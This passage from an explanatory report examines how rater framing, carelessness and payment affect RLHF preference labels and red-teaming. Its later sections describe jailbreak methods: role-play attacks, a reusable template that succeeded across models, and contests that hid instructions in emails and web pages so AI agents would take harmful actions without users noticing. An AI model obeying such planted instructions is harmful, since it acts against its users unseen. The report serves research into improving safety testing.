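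The researchers then showed photographs or comments to workers on Mechanical Turk. They asked some workers only whether each of the three features was present, without showing them the code, and counted a report of any feature as a violation. They showed other workers the code and asked whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged every item under each method.

Workers found fewer violations when they were asked about the rule, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For meals, the answers differed significantly on 37.8% of items, and on 63.3% of those where workers disagreed most about the features. For comments, they differed significantly on only 3.5% of items, which is no more than chance might produce,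 but the average difference was still significant.

Some of the gap could come from errors adding up across features. If workers mistakenly see each absent feature 10% of the time, they will report at least one of the three on 27% of harmless items. But workers who judged the rule and then said which features were present reported 11 of the 12 features less often than the others did. Balagopalan and colleagues suggested that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgement could harm someone. Calling a skirt short only describes it, but saying that it breaks the dress code could get the wearer into trouble.

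Another group answered the questions about features but was also told the context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. Their answers still differed from those of people who judged the rule. For meals and dogs, the context made no significant difference. A vendor that adds a sentence of background to a badly chosen question may therefore get much the same labels as before, and would do better to ask the question it wants answered.

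The difference carried over to AI models trained on the feature answers, which were worse at predicting people's judgements of the rules and found too many violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding errors to 20–40% of the labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. The workers who answered the questions about features may have been careful, but their answers were unsuited to predicting judgements of the rules.

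### Raters who have to guess

Raters already know or suspect that they are working on AI, so hiding how a label will be used leaves them to guess, and their answers may not be neutral. The control groups in the ultimatum experiments did give roughly neutral answers, but they had no reason to think about training.

Suppose an answer describes a minor side effect of a medicine in an alarming way. A rater who thinks the label will feed a filter that blocks harmful answers may let it pass, because blocking it would deprive people of useful information, while a rater who thinks the label will train the chatbot's style may mark it down. The developer will see only that the two disagree. More careful reading would not resolve the disagreement, because it comes from their different guesses about how the label will be used.

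Even correct guesses about how the labels will be used can cause problems if only some raters make them. A rater who recognises the product from the conversations may judge as part of its audience, while a colleague who doesn't recognise it judges as an individual reader. The developer can't separate the two groups afterwards unless it asks raters what they thought the labels were for.

### Better judgement or steering?

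Telling raters how their labels will be used could improve the labels. People often enjoy things they would not recommend to others, so a developer that asks only what raters like may build a model the raters would not endorse. In the experiments by Treiman and colleagues, participants who were told that their choices would train an AI favoured fairness more than the control group did. If the aim was an AI that makes fair offers, their choices were the better training data.

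But disclosure also tells people that they have some power over a model, and they may use that power in ways the developer did not intend. "Other people might have different agendas," Treiman told WashU. An extreme case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Treiman and colleagues recount that users deliberately taught it to be racist and antisemitic, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Paid raters risk losing their jobs if they do anything so obvious. But a rater who thinks chatbots are too cautious could favour the bolder answer in every close comparison, which would be harder to notice because they could give a plausible reason each time.

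The experiments alone can't show which group gave better answers, because that depends on what the developer wants the labels to represent. If the labels are meant to predict how people will respond to offers in ordinary life, the participants who thought they were training an AI gave distorted answers. But the control group answered the wrong question if the developer wants to know what people think an AI should offer.

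### Extension, evidence and authority

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot on people's judgements.

Under the extension model, raters apply the developer's views to cases the developer has no time to judge. OpenAI's researchers took this approach in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly for agreeing with them. A developer using the extension model can overrule any label it thinks is wrong.

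Under the evidence model, raters give the developer information it lacks, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. A developer that ignores this information risks being wrong. Coyne places early work at Anthropic under this model because its researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

Under the authority model, raters' choices count because of who the raters are. They act as a small legislature for the public, and the developer has a reason to follow their decision even if it disagrees with them. Coyne argues that a single rater has no such authority. The group has to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer probably has to agree to be guided by it. Professionals a vendor recruits for their expertise would not qualify.

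The first three columns of the table follow Coyne's argument. The last is an inference from it.

| Role of the label | Question that fits | Check that fits | Should raters know the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits company policy? | The developer's own labels, or agreement between raters | Yes, if the policy depends on it |
| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters | Usually unnecessary |
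| Evidence about preferences | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither of these | Only if the preference is about that use |
| Authority | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither of these | Yes, or they can't decide responsibly |

Coyne classes a question as an appeal to authority if it mentions how the labels will affect the system. So if a developer wants a factual judgement but tells raters that they are deciding what the chatbot may say, the raters could vote on that instead of judging the facts. The developer can avoid this by asking about the fact separately. It can also tell raters what the labels are for without revealing which model wrote which answer, so that nobody can favour the client's new version.

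The opposite mistake is to promise raters influence and then dismiss them for disagreeing with the developer. Golden questions can lead to such dismissals if the known answer is the developer's own opinion. Such questions make sense when raters are meant to extend the developer's judgement, but they remove the independent views needed when raters are meant to have authority.

Vague instructions leave raters to choose their own role. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which they could judge by company policy, their own views or the community's standards. Coyne calls the resulting mixture of labels fragmentation and suggests that it may partly explain why raters so often disagree. The argument is philosophical, and Coyne recommends experiments on how instructions affect what raters do.

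### Two answers about ibuprofen

Imagine that a user who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Answer A is short and friendly, and tells the user an occasional dose is fine for most people. Answer B is longer and explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, when taken with some blood pressure tablets, harm the kidneys. It recommends trying paracetamol first and asking a pharmacist.

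Suppose a vendor asks 100 raters which of two answers they like, and 60 choose A because it is clear and doesn't lecture them. It asks another 100 which answer patients should receive. These raters think of an older patient with weak kidneys, and only 30 choose A. Both groups read the answers with equal care. By the formula that links labels to scores, a reward model trained on the first group's labels would score A 0.41 points above B, and one trained on the second group's labels would score A 0.85 points below B.

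Now suppose that the vendor asks only which answer is better. Half of the raters take this to mean the answer they like, and the other half take it to mean the answer patients should get. About 45% choose A, and the reward model learns to score B slightly higher, by 0.20 points. Two raters picked at random agree only 50.5% of the time, barely more than chance. The vendor might conclude that its raters are careless and start dismissing people, even though the problem is the ambiguous question.

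Raters are more tempted to steer when they are asked what patients should receive. Suppose a tenth of the raters believe chatbots should never give medical advice, and always choose whichever answer sends the user to a professional. This barely matters for the ibuprofen question, because most of the other raters prefer B too. But on a request to explain the word "hypertension", the other raters might prefer, by 55% to 45%, a plain definition to one that ends with advice to see a doctor. The steering raters would cut overall support for the plain definition to 49.5% and reverse the result.

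Even "which should patients receive" combines several questions. One is whether ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, which is a matter of fact, like Coyne's example of whether a chatbot has the dosage of a medicine right. Pharmacists could answer it, and their answer should not depend on how the labels will be used. The vendor could check this by telling a random half of them that the labels will train a public chatbot. If that half reports more dangers, disclosure has biased the factual labels. Another question is how friendly the answer should sound. This is largely the developer's choice, so raters can follow its style guide. A third is whether a chatbot should give such advice at all without referring the user to a professional. A representative group of the public should decide this, and they would need to know exactly what their decision will change.

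## How careless preference labels change the trained model

In the ibuprofen example, two groups of raters read the same answers with equal care, yet the reward models trained on their labels scored answers differently. Carelessness can change a reward model too, and the harm depends on what careless raters do instead of reading. Some click at random, while others follow a shortcut such as choosing the longer answer. Researchers have measured the harm from such labels, mostly by adding errors to existing data. None recorded what the raters knew about the use or results of their work, so the findings can't show that raters label carelessly because they don't see its impact.

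### Coin flips and longer answers

Statisticians call the formula that links labels to scores the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It converts the gap d between two answers' scores into the chance that a rater prefers A to B, and it also works backwards. If A wins a share p of the comparisons, the gap that best fits the labels is the log-odds:

d = ln(p / (1 − p))

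Suppose careful raters prefer A 80% of the time, which gives a gap of 1.39. Now suppose that 30% of the labels come from people who flip a coin. A's share becomes:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

The gap falls to 0.90, but the reward model still ranks A above B. Coin flips are equally likely to pick either answer, so they can hide the careful raters' preference but can reverse it only by chance in a small sample. Their main drawback is that the developer needs more data. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the preference would take about 20 careful labels, or just over 40 of the mixed ones.

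If the careless 30% always pick the longer answer instead, and B is longer, they do far more harm. A's share drops to 56% and the gap to 0.24. Once these raters supply more than 37.5% of the labels, most labels favor B. Collecting more labels only makes the wrong result look more certain.

The shortcut also distorts comparisons in which the better answer is the longer one, raising A's share to 86% and the gap to 1.82. A reward model trained on both kinds of pair can fit them by giving the longer answer a bonus. The two gaps imply that A's better quality adds 1.03 to its score and that being longer adds 0.79. The length bonus would therefore be about three quarters as large as the model's score for a difference in quality that persuaded 80% of careful raters, and the model would apply the same bonus to answers that no rater had seen.

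A rater's habit of always clicking on the left is easier to neutralise than a habit of choosing by length. If the software puts each answer on the left or right at random, the labels from always clicking left are no worse than coin flips. Shuffling doesn't remove a length preference, because an answer is the same length on either side.

Raters who have stopped caring but want to keep their jobs probably don't choose at random very often. They have a reason to pick an answer that looks defensible, and a long answer with headings usually does. Raters who try hard can also learn to favor long answers from a reviewer who likes them. Missing feedback could therefore lead to systematic errors, which are more harmful than random ones, though this is a guess about how raters behave.

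### From the scores to the chatbot

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) worked out how a small shift in labels caused by the rater's state, such as mood, attention or stress, could grow during training. They suspect that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Raters at one vendor often share deadlines and distressing material, so many could shift in the same direction.

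If careless raters produce a fraction f of the labels, and carelessness shifts their preference by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ. For example, a 15-point shift in 20% of the labels moves the overall preference by 3 points, which turns an even split into 53% against 47% and creates a score gap of 0.12.

Even a small bonus for the wrong feature can matter because the chatbot is trained to earn high scores. A penalty normally keeps it from straying too far from its earlier version. In the ideal case, adding Δ to the score gap between two answers multiplies the odds of the favoured one by e^(Δ/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, adding 0.12 more than triples the odds. Changing the strength of the penalty does not remove the bonus. Labels chosen by coin flip have a milder effect because they shrink all the gaps by roughly similar proportions, and a developer can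 offset much of this by weakening the penalty.

Nobody has tested the rater-state theory on data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, a way to audit models and a plan for a pilot study, and the numbers in their calculations are only illustrative. Most of their evidence on strain comes from content moderators, who do a different job. The pilot would use 200 prompts and three public versions of one model to test whether software can reliably measure the comforting style. Even a positive result wouldn't show that strained raters caused the style. For that, researchers would need experiments on raters or the companies' records of who rated what, and when.

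In theory, even a thousand raters won't cancel out individual quirks if they resemble one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters. A shared belief that nobody uses the labels could similarly reduce the information they provide, if it led raters to take the same shortcut.

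### Experiments that add mistakes on purpose

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) tests how wrong labels affect a language model. The researchers took 19,852 comparisons from a public dataset, reversed some of them at random, and trained a small model on the result. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the model to the labels without a separate reward model. An automatic judge then compared this model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained on the original labels. If the reversed labels had done no harm, each model would have won about half the time.

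The model won 45.9% of these comparisons when 10% of the labels were reversed, 41.7% at 20% and 34.5% at 30%. A label chosen by coin flip does half as much harm as a reversed one, because it matches the original half the time. Choosing 30% of the labels by coin flip, as in the earlier example, is therefore equivalent to reversing 15% of them, which would give a win rate of about 44%.

These figures allow a rough guess at how much discouraged raters might harm a model. People marking tumour cells who were told that nobody would use their work were about 7 percentage points less accurate than those who were told nothing. If preference raters who are normally right 80% of the time lost as much accuracy, and their extra mistakes were random, the effect would be like reversing 12% of the labels. The model's win rate would then fall from 50% to about 45%. That loss is noticeable but not disastrous,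 and most raters are never told that their work is useless.

The harm seems to grow faster as errors become more common. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that ten more wrong labels per hundred lowered performance by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but at 50%, when the labels contained no information, it made the model worse.

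The same experiments compared three types of noise and found that they did similar harm when they were equally frequent. This weakens the claim that patterned errors are worse, unless none of the three consistently favoured something irrelevant, such as length. Luo and colleagues tested such a pattern in simulations, where they knew the true preferences and could measure how far the learned ones pointed in the wrong direction. The average error was about 0.15 with correct labels, 0.38 with random reversals, and 0.59 with reversals tied to an irrelevant feature. The best correction method reduced the error from tied reversals only to 0.57.

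*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) also reports that systematic errors do more damage than random ones. Programs that learned to predict human scores performed fairly well when 30% of the training scores were random. They did worse when raters scored consistently too high or too low, or used too little of the scale. But the published figures for these systematic errors are for 50% contamination, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The result also applies more to scores than to preference labels, because a rater who gives every answer two extra points will still prefer the same answer.

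Developers can repair some of the damage from random errors. *PLC-DPO* (Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method that estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or a tie. Luo and colleagues tested it alongside their own method, which gives less weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts. With 30% of the labels reversed, models trained with either method still won about 54% of comparisons against a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. Both methods also won more than half when no labels were reversed, so some of the gain must come from something other than repairing the added errors.

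These methods are much better at training models than at identifying careless people. In the language-model test, Luo and colleagues' method flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, and at least half of the labels it flagged had not been reversed. A vendor that used these flags to discipline raters would punish many of them without cause.

Knowing who gave each label helps correct for unreliable raters. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimated a reliability β for each worker along with the items' scores. They modelled the chance that a worker prefers A to B as 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where d is A's score minus B's. A β of 1 describes a good rater, 0 one who guesses at random, and −1 one who tends to prefer the worse answer. They tested this on 250,249 real judgements of which of two faces was older. Before they added any spammers, estimating reliability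 raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.2%. But as they added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all workers, the ordinary Bradley–Terry rankings became much worse, while those that allowed for reliability held up.

Such a method can learn even from a saboteur, like the contractor who told Cox about picking the worst answer on purpose, because consistently wrong choices help identify the right ones. It would have more trouble with raters who just pick the longer answer, because if longer answers usually win, those raters look reliable even when they read nothing. Age guesses can also be checked against the true age of the person pictured, while many preference questions have no correct answer to check against.

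A developer that checks only how accurately its models classify test labels may not notice the harm. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), models trained on noisier labels won fewer comparisons, but their accuracy at classifying test labels barely changed, and in one version it rose slightly.

### Raters who contradict themselves

In real data, nobody knows which labels are careless, so Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for contradictions. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, they found 44 cases where one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that only repeated the prompt.

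The 47 looks careless, since the chatbot had plainly failed. The greeting is less clear, because even a careful reader would struggle to form an opinion of "Hi there!" The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real preference. In 14, there were several reasonable ways to judge the answer, and the rater had probably used different ones. They attributed only four to confusion or inattention. Because they relied on their own interpretation and examined only contradictory cases, these counts don't show how common each problem is.

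Ghafouri and colleagues then analyzed PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. For each person, they compared how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts that person had rated. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher than the other half's. According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points out of 100.

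The detailed results are less dramatic. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half that. In simulated panels of five raters, verdicts changed on 17 prompts when all five were consistent raters and on 11 when all five were inconsistent. The 18.6% may combine these two counts. Still, the choice of raters clearly changed some safety verdicts. If the stricter raters were right, the others' labels would make a model too permissive, and more labels from the same mix of people wouldn't correct this.

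But the stricter raters may not have been the careful ones. The consistency measure could give lower scores to raters who notice that prompts on the same theme aren't equally harmful. For example, a rater might see little harm in a question about how a school records grades, but a lot in a request for pupils' personal details. Their privacy ratings would vary, so they would look less consistent than someone who condemns every prompt about schoolchildren's records. This might explain why the consistent raters were stricter.

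Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model, and they say the question is open. They also report that contradictions persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that age, education and politics hardly predicted who was inconsistent. So a vendor probably couldn't screen out inconsistent raters before hiring them.

### Why disagreement proves little

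Developers have long used agreement between raters as a sign of quality. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reported that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and called this poor. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Agreement was 77.3% in a separate group whose labels OpenAI didn't use for training. In *TaP* (2025), human agreement approached 80% on a sample of 300 comparisons. The tasks differ too much for these figures to show that raters have become more careful.

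Anthropic's 63% has at least two very different explanations. If careful people split 75% to 25% on a typical comparison, two of them will agree 62.5% of the time:

0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

Crowdworkers and researchers could agree on 63% of comparisons without anyone being careless. But if every comparison had one clearly better answer and the researchers always found it, 63% agreement would mean that the crowdworkers had guessed at random on about three quarters of the comparisons. The percentage alone can't show which explanation is closer to the truth.

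Some comparisons divide people much more than others. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes one pair of summaries that split 22 raters evenly and another that got a unanimous verdict. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that people agreed less when the systems they compared were close in quality, and much more when one was good, one middling and one poor. So agreement could fall as a developer's models become closer in quality, even if its raters work as carefully as before.

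People also want different things. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers among common errors in the data, but notes that one user may want the detail that another finds too wordy. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that all raters share one underlying preference, whereas real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

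Expertise alone can change many labels. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analyses 10,461 comparisons that both crowdworkers and screened experts judged, and reports large disagreement between the two groups on individual items. An expert may notice an error that a crowdworker could not have spotted.

Estimates of "noise" in preference data may include honest differences of opinion as well as careless labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, are noisy, but it also acknowledges that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. A developer that deleted all these labels could remove minority views along with careless clicks.

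Attention checks don't guarantee that raters will agree. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed AI assistants' answers in a study with attention checks. Agreement between each person and the average of the others was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers suspected that limited knowledge or too little time was the cause. High agreement doesn't prove that raters were careful either, since raters who all pick the longer answer agree every time.

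### What carelessness looks like

A single label is very little evidence of whether it is faithful or reversed, even for somebody who knows the true scores. Luo and colleagues calculated the lowest possible error rate in telling the two apart, if both are equally likely beforehand. It is 1 / (1 + e^d), where d is the score gap. For the pair that careful raters split 80% to 20%, the error rate is 20%. For an evenly matched pair, it is 50%, no better than guessing.

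A vendor learns more by tracking each rater over many comparisons. It can tell several kinds of rater apart by showing them a comparison again later, sometimes with the answers swapped. The table shows the pattern to expect from each kind.

| Rater | Same comparison again | Again, with sides swapped | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Same answer half the time | Same answer half the time | Often too short to read both |
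| Always clicks on the left | Same answer | The other answer | Often too short to read both |
| Always picks the longer answer | Same answer | Same answer | Often too short to read both |
| Reads carefully, has unusual tastes | Usually the same answer | Usually the same answer | Enough to read both |
| Reads carefully, has no settled view | Often changes | Often changes | Enough to read both |

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that raters don't just remember their first choice. A rater who chose at random would match their earlier choice on 15 or more of 20 repeats only about 2% of the time. The repeats should include pairs with a clear difference in quality, because careful raters also change their minds when the two responses are about equally good.

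To catch a rater who always picks the longer answer, the vendor can check the rater's choices on pairs in which the extra length is only filler, or include such pairs as golden questions. A rater who goes by length will choose the padded answer, which a rater who prefers useful detail should reject.

Response times help distinguish the first three rows of the table from the last two. Two answers of 500 words each take about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a choice after 20 seconds is suspicious, though one answer may contain an obvious mistake in its first line. Slow work is even weaker evidence of care, because the survey participants whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the others, if anything.

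It also helps to see where a rater disagrees with colleagues. In *TASTE* (2026), groups of five designers judged AI-generated graphics. In one group, the pair that disagreed most included the same designer on all five aspects of aesthetics. The researchers contrast this with a split into factions, where people side with different colleagues in a structured way. They suggest giving the designer's labels less weight or collecting them again, but not excluding the designer. This seems sensible, because the designer may be careless or may just have unusual taste, and a second round of labels would help show which.

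These checks need records of who made each label, and ideally of when and on which side each answer appeared. Few public datasets have them. *Whose Gold?* reports two failed attempts to compare groups of raters in other datasets. PRISM assigns each conversation to one person, so no two people rate the same item, and HelpSteer2 contains combined scores with no record of who gave them. Vendors and developers may keep fuller records, but outsiders usually can't tell whether a commercial model's labels came from careless raters or from careful ones who disagreed.

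## Red-teaming: repeated attacks and unanswered reports

A red team is most useful when it finds faults that nobody knew about. If ten red-teamers report the same fault, the last nine reports add little, whereas ten careful raters comparing the same two answers give the developer a better estimate of which one people prefer. Bored or hurried red-teamers can therefore do harm that is easy to miss, because they may deliver thousands of successful attacks and still leave the worst faults undiscovered.

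### Many successes, few faults

Suppose each attack has a chance p of exposing a certain fault. The chance that a red team finds the fault at least once in n independent attacks is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A chatbot might have a common fault, which one varied attack in ten exposes, and a rare fault, which one in 10,000 exposes. A red team that made 40,000 varied attacks would have about 4,000 successes and a 98% chance of having found the rare fault. A second team might make the same number of attacks, but with three quarters of them copies of one trick with a few words changed. If the trick exposed the common fault half the time and never exposed the rare one, this team would have about 16,000 successes but only a 63% chance of having found the rare fault. A manager who looked only at the number of successes would think the second team had done four times as well.

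Repeated attacks are useful because they show how reliably a fault appears and give a developer many variants to train a model on. But a language model can write variants cheaply. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff testing OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, had GPT-4 write more prompts like those the red-teamers had written. In such a process, the developer needs people mainly to find the first example of each fault.

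### 38,961 attacks at Anthropic

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early programme at Anthropic in unusual detail. The researchers recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelance marketplace Upwork. They asked participants to make an AI assistant "behave badly" and suggested a few topics, but encouraged them to invent their own.

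Before each attack, red-teamers wrote a short description of their plan. The conversation usually lasted up to four turns. At each turn, the assistant gave two answers and red-teamers chose the more harmful one. These choices were also preference labels, and Anthropic used many of them to train a reward model. At the end, red-teamers rated their own success from 0 to 4. They did not know which of several versions of the assistant they were attacking.

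About 50 people made about 80% of the 38,961 attacks, roughly 620 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. Ganguli and colleagues checked whether differences between individual red-teamers had distorted their comparison of the assistants, and their main results held. But a red team can compare models fairly and still miss faults. If one person in 100 would think of a certain kind of attack, a group of 324 has a 96% chance of including such a person, while a group of 50 has only about a 40% chance. The less active red-teamers also contributed attacks, so the loss of variety was probably smaller than these figures suggest.

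Some of the attacks followed a template. A worker would ask for an insulting word about some target, beginning with a given letter, then change the target and the letter and ask again. Ganguli and colleagues linked this to pay, because people on Mechanical Turk earn more by finishing more tasks. They wrote only that "some" workers did it, which could mean a handful, but if even one of the most active workers did, hundreds of attacks could be variations on a single idea.

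Anthropic's own staff found that they could successfully attack the assistant by asking it to play a malevolent character, a type of attack that did not appear in the crowdworkers' data. The data also contained no attacks that used the models' ability to write code, although the models had been trained on some code.

Pay may not explain these gaps. Staff found the role-playing fault in assistants trained with human feedback, which received only about 7,900 of the attacks. Nearly half of all the attacks went to one other version, because Anthropic wanted training data from it. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that more experts might have tried attacks involving code. They could also have mentioned code in the instructions, but kept them open to encourage creativity. The gaps show that a large number of attacks doesn't guarantee coverage, but they don't show that better-paid or better-informed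 crowdworkers would have filled them.

Even the number of successes was uncertain. Red-teamers considered about 35% of their attacks successful. Three reviewers then judged each of 1,000 attacks, and their verdicts and the red-teamers' own often differed. On a yes-or-no judgment, agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some attacks asked for dangerous technical instructions, and Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure the people rating the answers knew enough to tell whether the instructions would work.

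### Four sets an hour instead of two

Anthropic paid people on Mechanical Turk $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and found that they could finish at least two sets an hour. At $8.50 a set, two sets an hour would earn them $17, and they could double that by cutting the average conversation from six minutes to three. Filling in the blanks of a form makes that easy. This is the multitask problem again, because conversations are easy to count but their originality is hard to judge. The Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour, so rushing didn't raise their pay.

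A bonus for new faults could make up for this, but it would have to be large. Someone working at the faster pace earns $1.70 per conversation, so three extra minutes of thought cost them $1.70. If those minutes raise the chance of finding a new kind of fault by one in 500, the bonus has to be at least $850 to make thinking worthwhile, though a red-teamer who enjoys looking for faults needs less.

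Ganguli and colleagues reported that many of Anthropic's red-teamers enjoyed the task and felt motivated by a mission to make AI less harmful. The instructions had explained why Anthropic was collecting the attacks, which is information many raters lack. Some red-teamers still took shortcuts, so knowing the purpose and wanting to help evidently did not prevent this across the whole group, though the people who filled in blanks may not have been the ones who felt a sense of mission.

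The evidence that attackers enjoyed the work is limited, because the published survey figures come from 49 responses by 15 people who reviewed finished attacks. These reviewers came from Upwork, earned at least $20 an hour and talked with the researchers every day on Slack. On a scale from 0 to 4, they averaged 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive, but only 0.92 for feeling inspired. One wrote that they loved being "part of a team to further train and advance this AI". Ganguli and colleagues published no comparable figures for the people who earned a fixed sum per set.

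Specialists in online safety had advised Anthropic to pay workers for their time, because quotas add to the stress of reading harmful material. Anthropic followed the advice for the review work but kept paying most attackers per set. Comparing the two groups wouldn't show how hourly pay affects the quality of attacks, because the groups also differed in their tasks, their contact with staff and how Anthropic had chosen them.

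### What prizes reward

Pay has varied widely since then. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people and the rest on automated attackers. Pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of expert work. Some organisers offered prizes, and some appealed to participants' wish to make AI safer. One organiser told participants that their contributions "could play a key role" in helping safety measures keep up with AI. The review did not test which incentives produced better attacks.

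*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long public contest on the platform of Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models for a share of $171,800. They could win prizes for their total number of successes, for speed and for being first to succeed. Participants saw the results of their attacks immediately and could appeal the automatic judge's decisions to human experts. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

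Many of the successful attacks resembled one another, and Zou and colleagues found clusters of nearly identical ones that worked on several models and in several scenarios. One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked for 33% to 58% of the harmful behaviours they tested on each of five models. At those rates, using the template in all 44 of the contest's scenarios would produce nearly 100 successes across the five models.

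A prize for the total number of successful attacks encourages people to reuse such a template everywhere. The template is an important discovery because it reveals a weakness that different companies' models share, but the developers learn most of this from the first few successes. When Zou and colleagues built a test set from the contest, they kept at most five attacks for each combination of model and scenario, or 4,700 in all.

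*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that made it even clearer how little the totals reveal. The contest offered $40,000 for hiding instructions in emails, web pages or code that an AI agent would read. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action without letting the user notice. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. As at Anthropic, a small number of people did much of the work.

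Those totals exclude only exact copies of an attack on the same model in the same scenario, so an attack with one extra comma counted as new. Dziemian and colleagues also found that successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. Participants may have kept finding new weaknesses, or they may have kept exploiting the same ones. A count of distinct weaknesses would help show which happened, since it should level off as people run out of new ideas.

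To spread participants' effort, the organisers wrote 41 scenarios, hid the models' names and gave each participant a random model to start with. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers. But each scenario specified the harmful action, so the contest rewarded new ways of causing harms that the organisers had already imagined. A participant who found a different kind of fault had no obvious way to win money for it.

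In another competition, described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, and a rival could take over the prize by finding a shorter one. The top scorer overall won $8,000. The organisers hoped the $200 prizes would encourage innovation, and they might. A shorter attack can also show developers which part of it matters. But someone can win by trimming an attack that others already know.

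The table lists what each kind of payment encourages. The last column is an inference, because none of these programmes compared kinds of payment while keeping everything else the same.

| Payment | Way to earn more | Likely effect on the search for new faults |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum per set of conversations | Finish sets faster | Encourages people to reuse attacks |
| Hourly wage | Work more hours | Leaves time to explore but doesn't reward it |
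| Pay only if the model fails | Break the model quickly | Favours attacks that worked before |
| Prize for most successes | Apply one attack widely | Finds shared weaknesses, then repeats them |
| Prize for first success | Get there before others | Favours untouched targets and speed |
| Prize for shortest attack | Trim a known attack | Clarifies known faults |

The third row describes the former Outlier worker, whose two-hour limit gave them good reason to avoid ideas that might take longer.

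Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, offered $7,500 to teams whose AI agents could solve security puzzles. They expected start-ups to compete for the publicity, but none of the nine they invited accepted. One start-up and three individuals came forward on their own. The contest measured AI's abilities, not its faults, but the response suggests that organisers can easily misjudge what will motivate skilled outsiders.

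### Finding what the instructions name

Red-teamers may also miss faults because nobody asked them to look for them. Feffer and colleagues tested how much instructions matter, using AI attackers in place of people. They rewrote five real sets of instructions, including Anthropic's, into 45 versions that named different harms in more or less detail, and used these to launch 22,500 attacks on five models.

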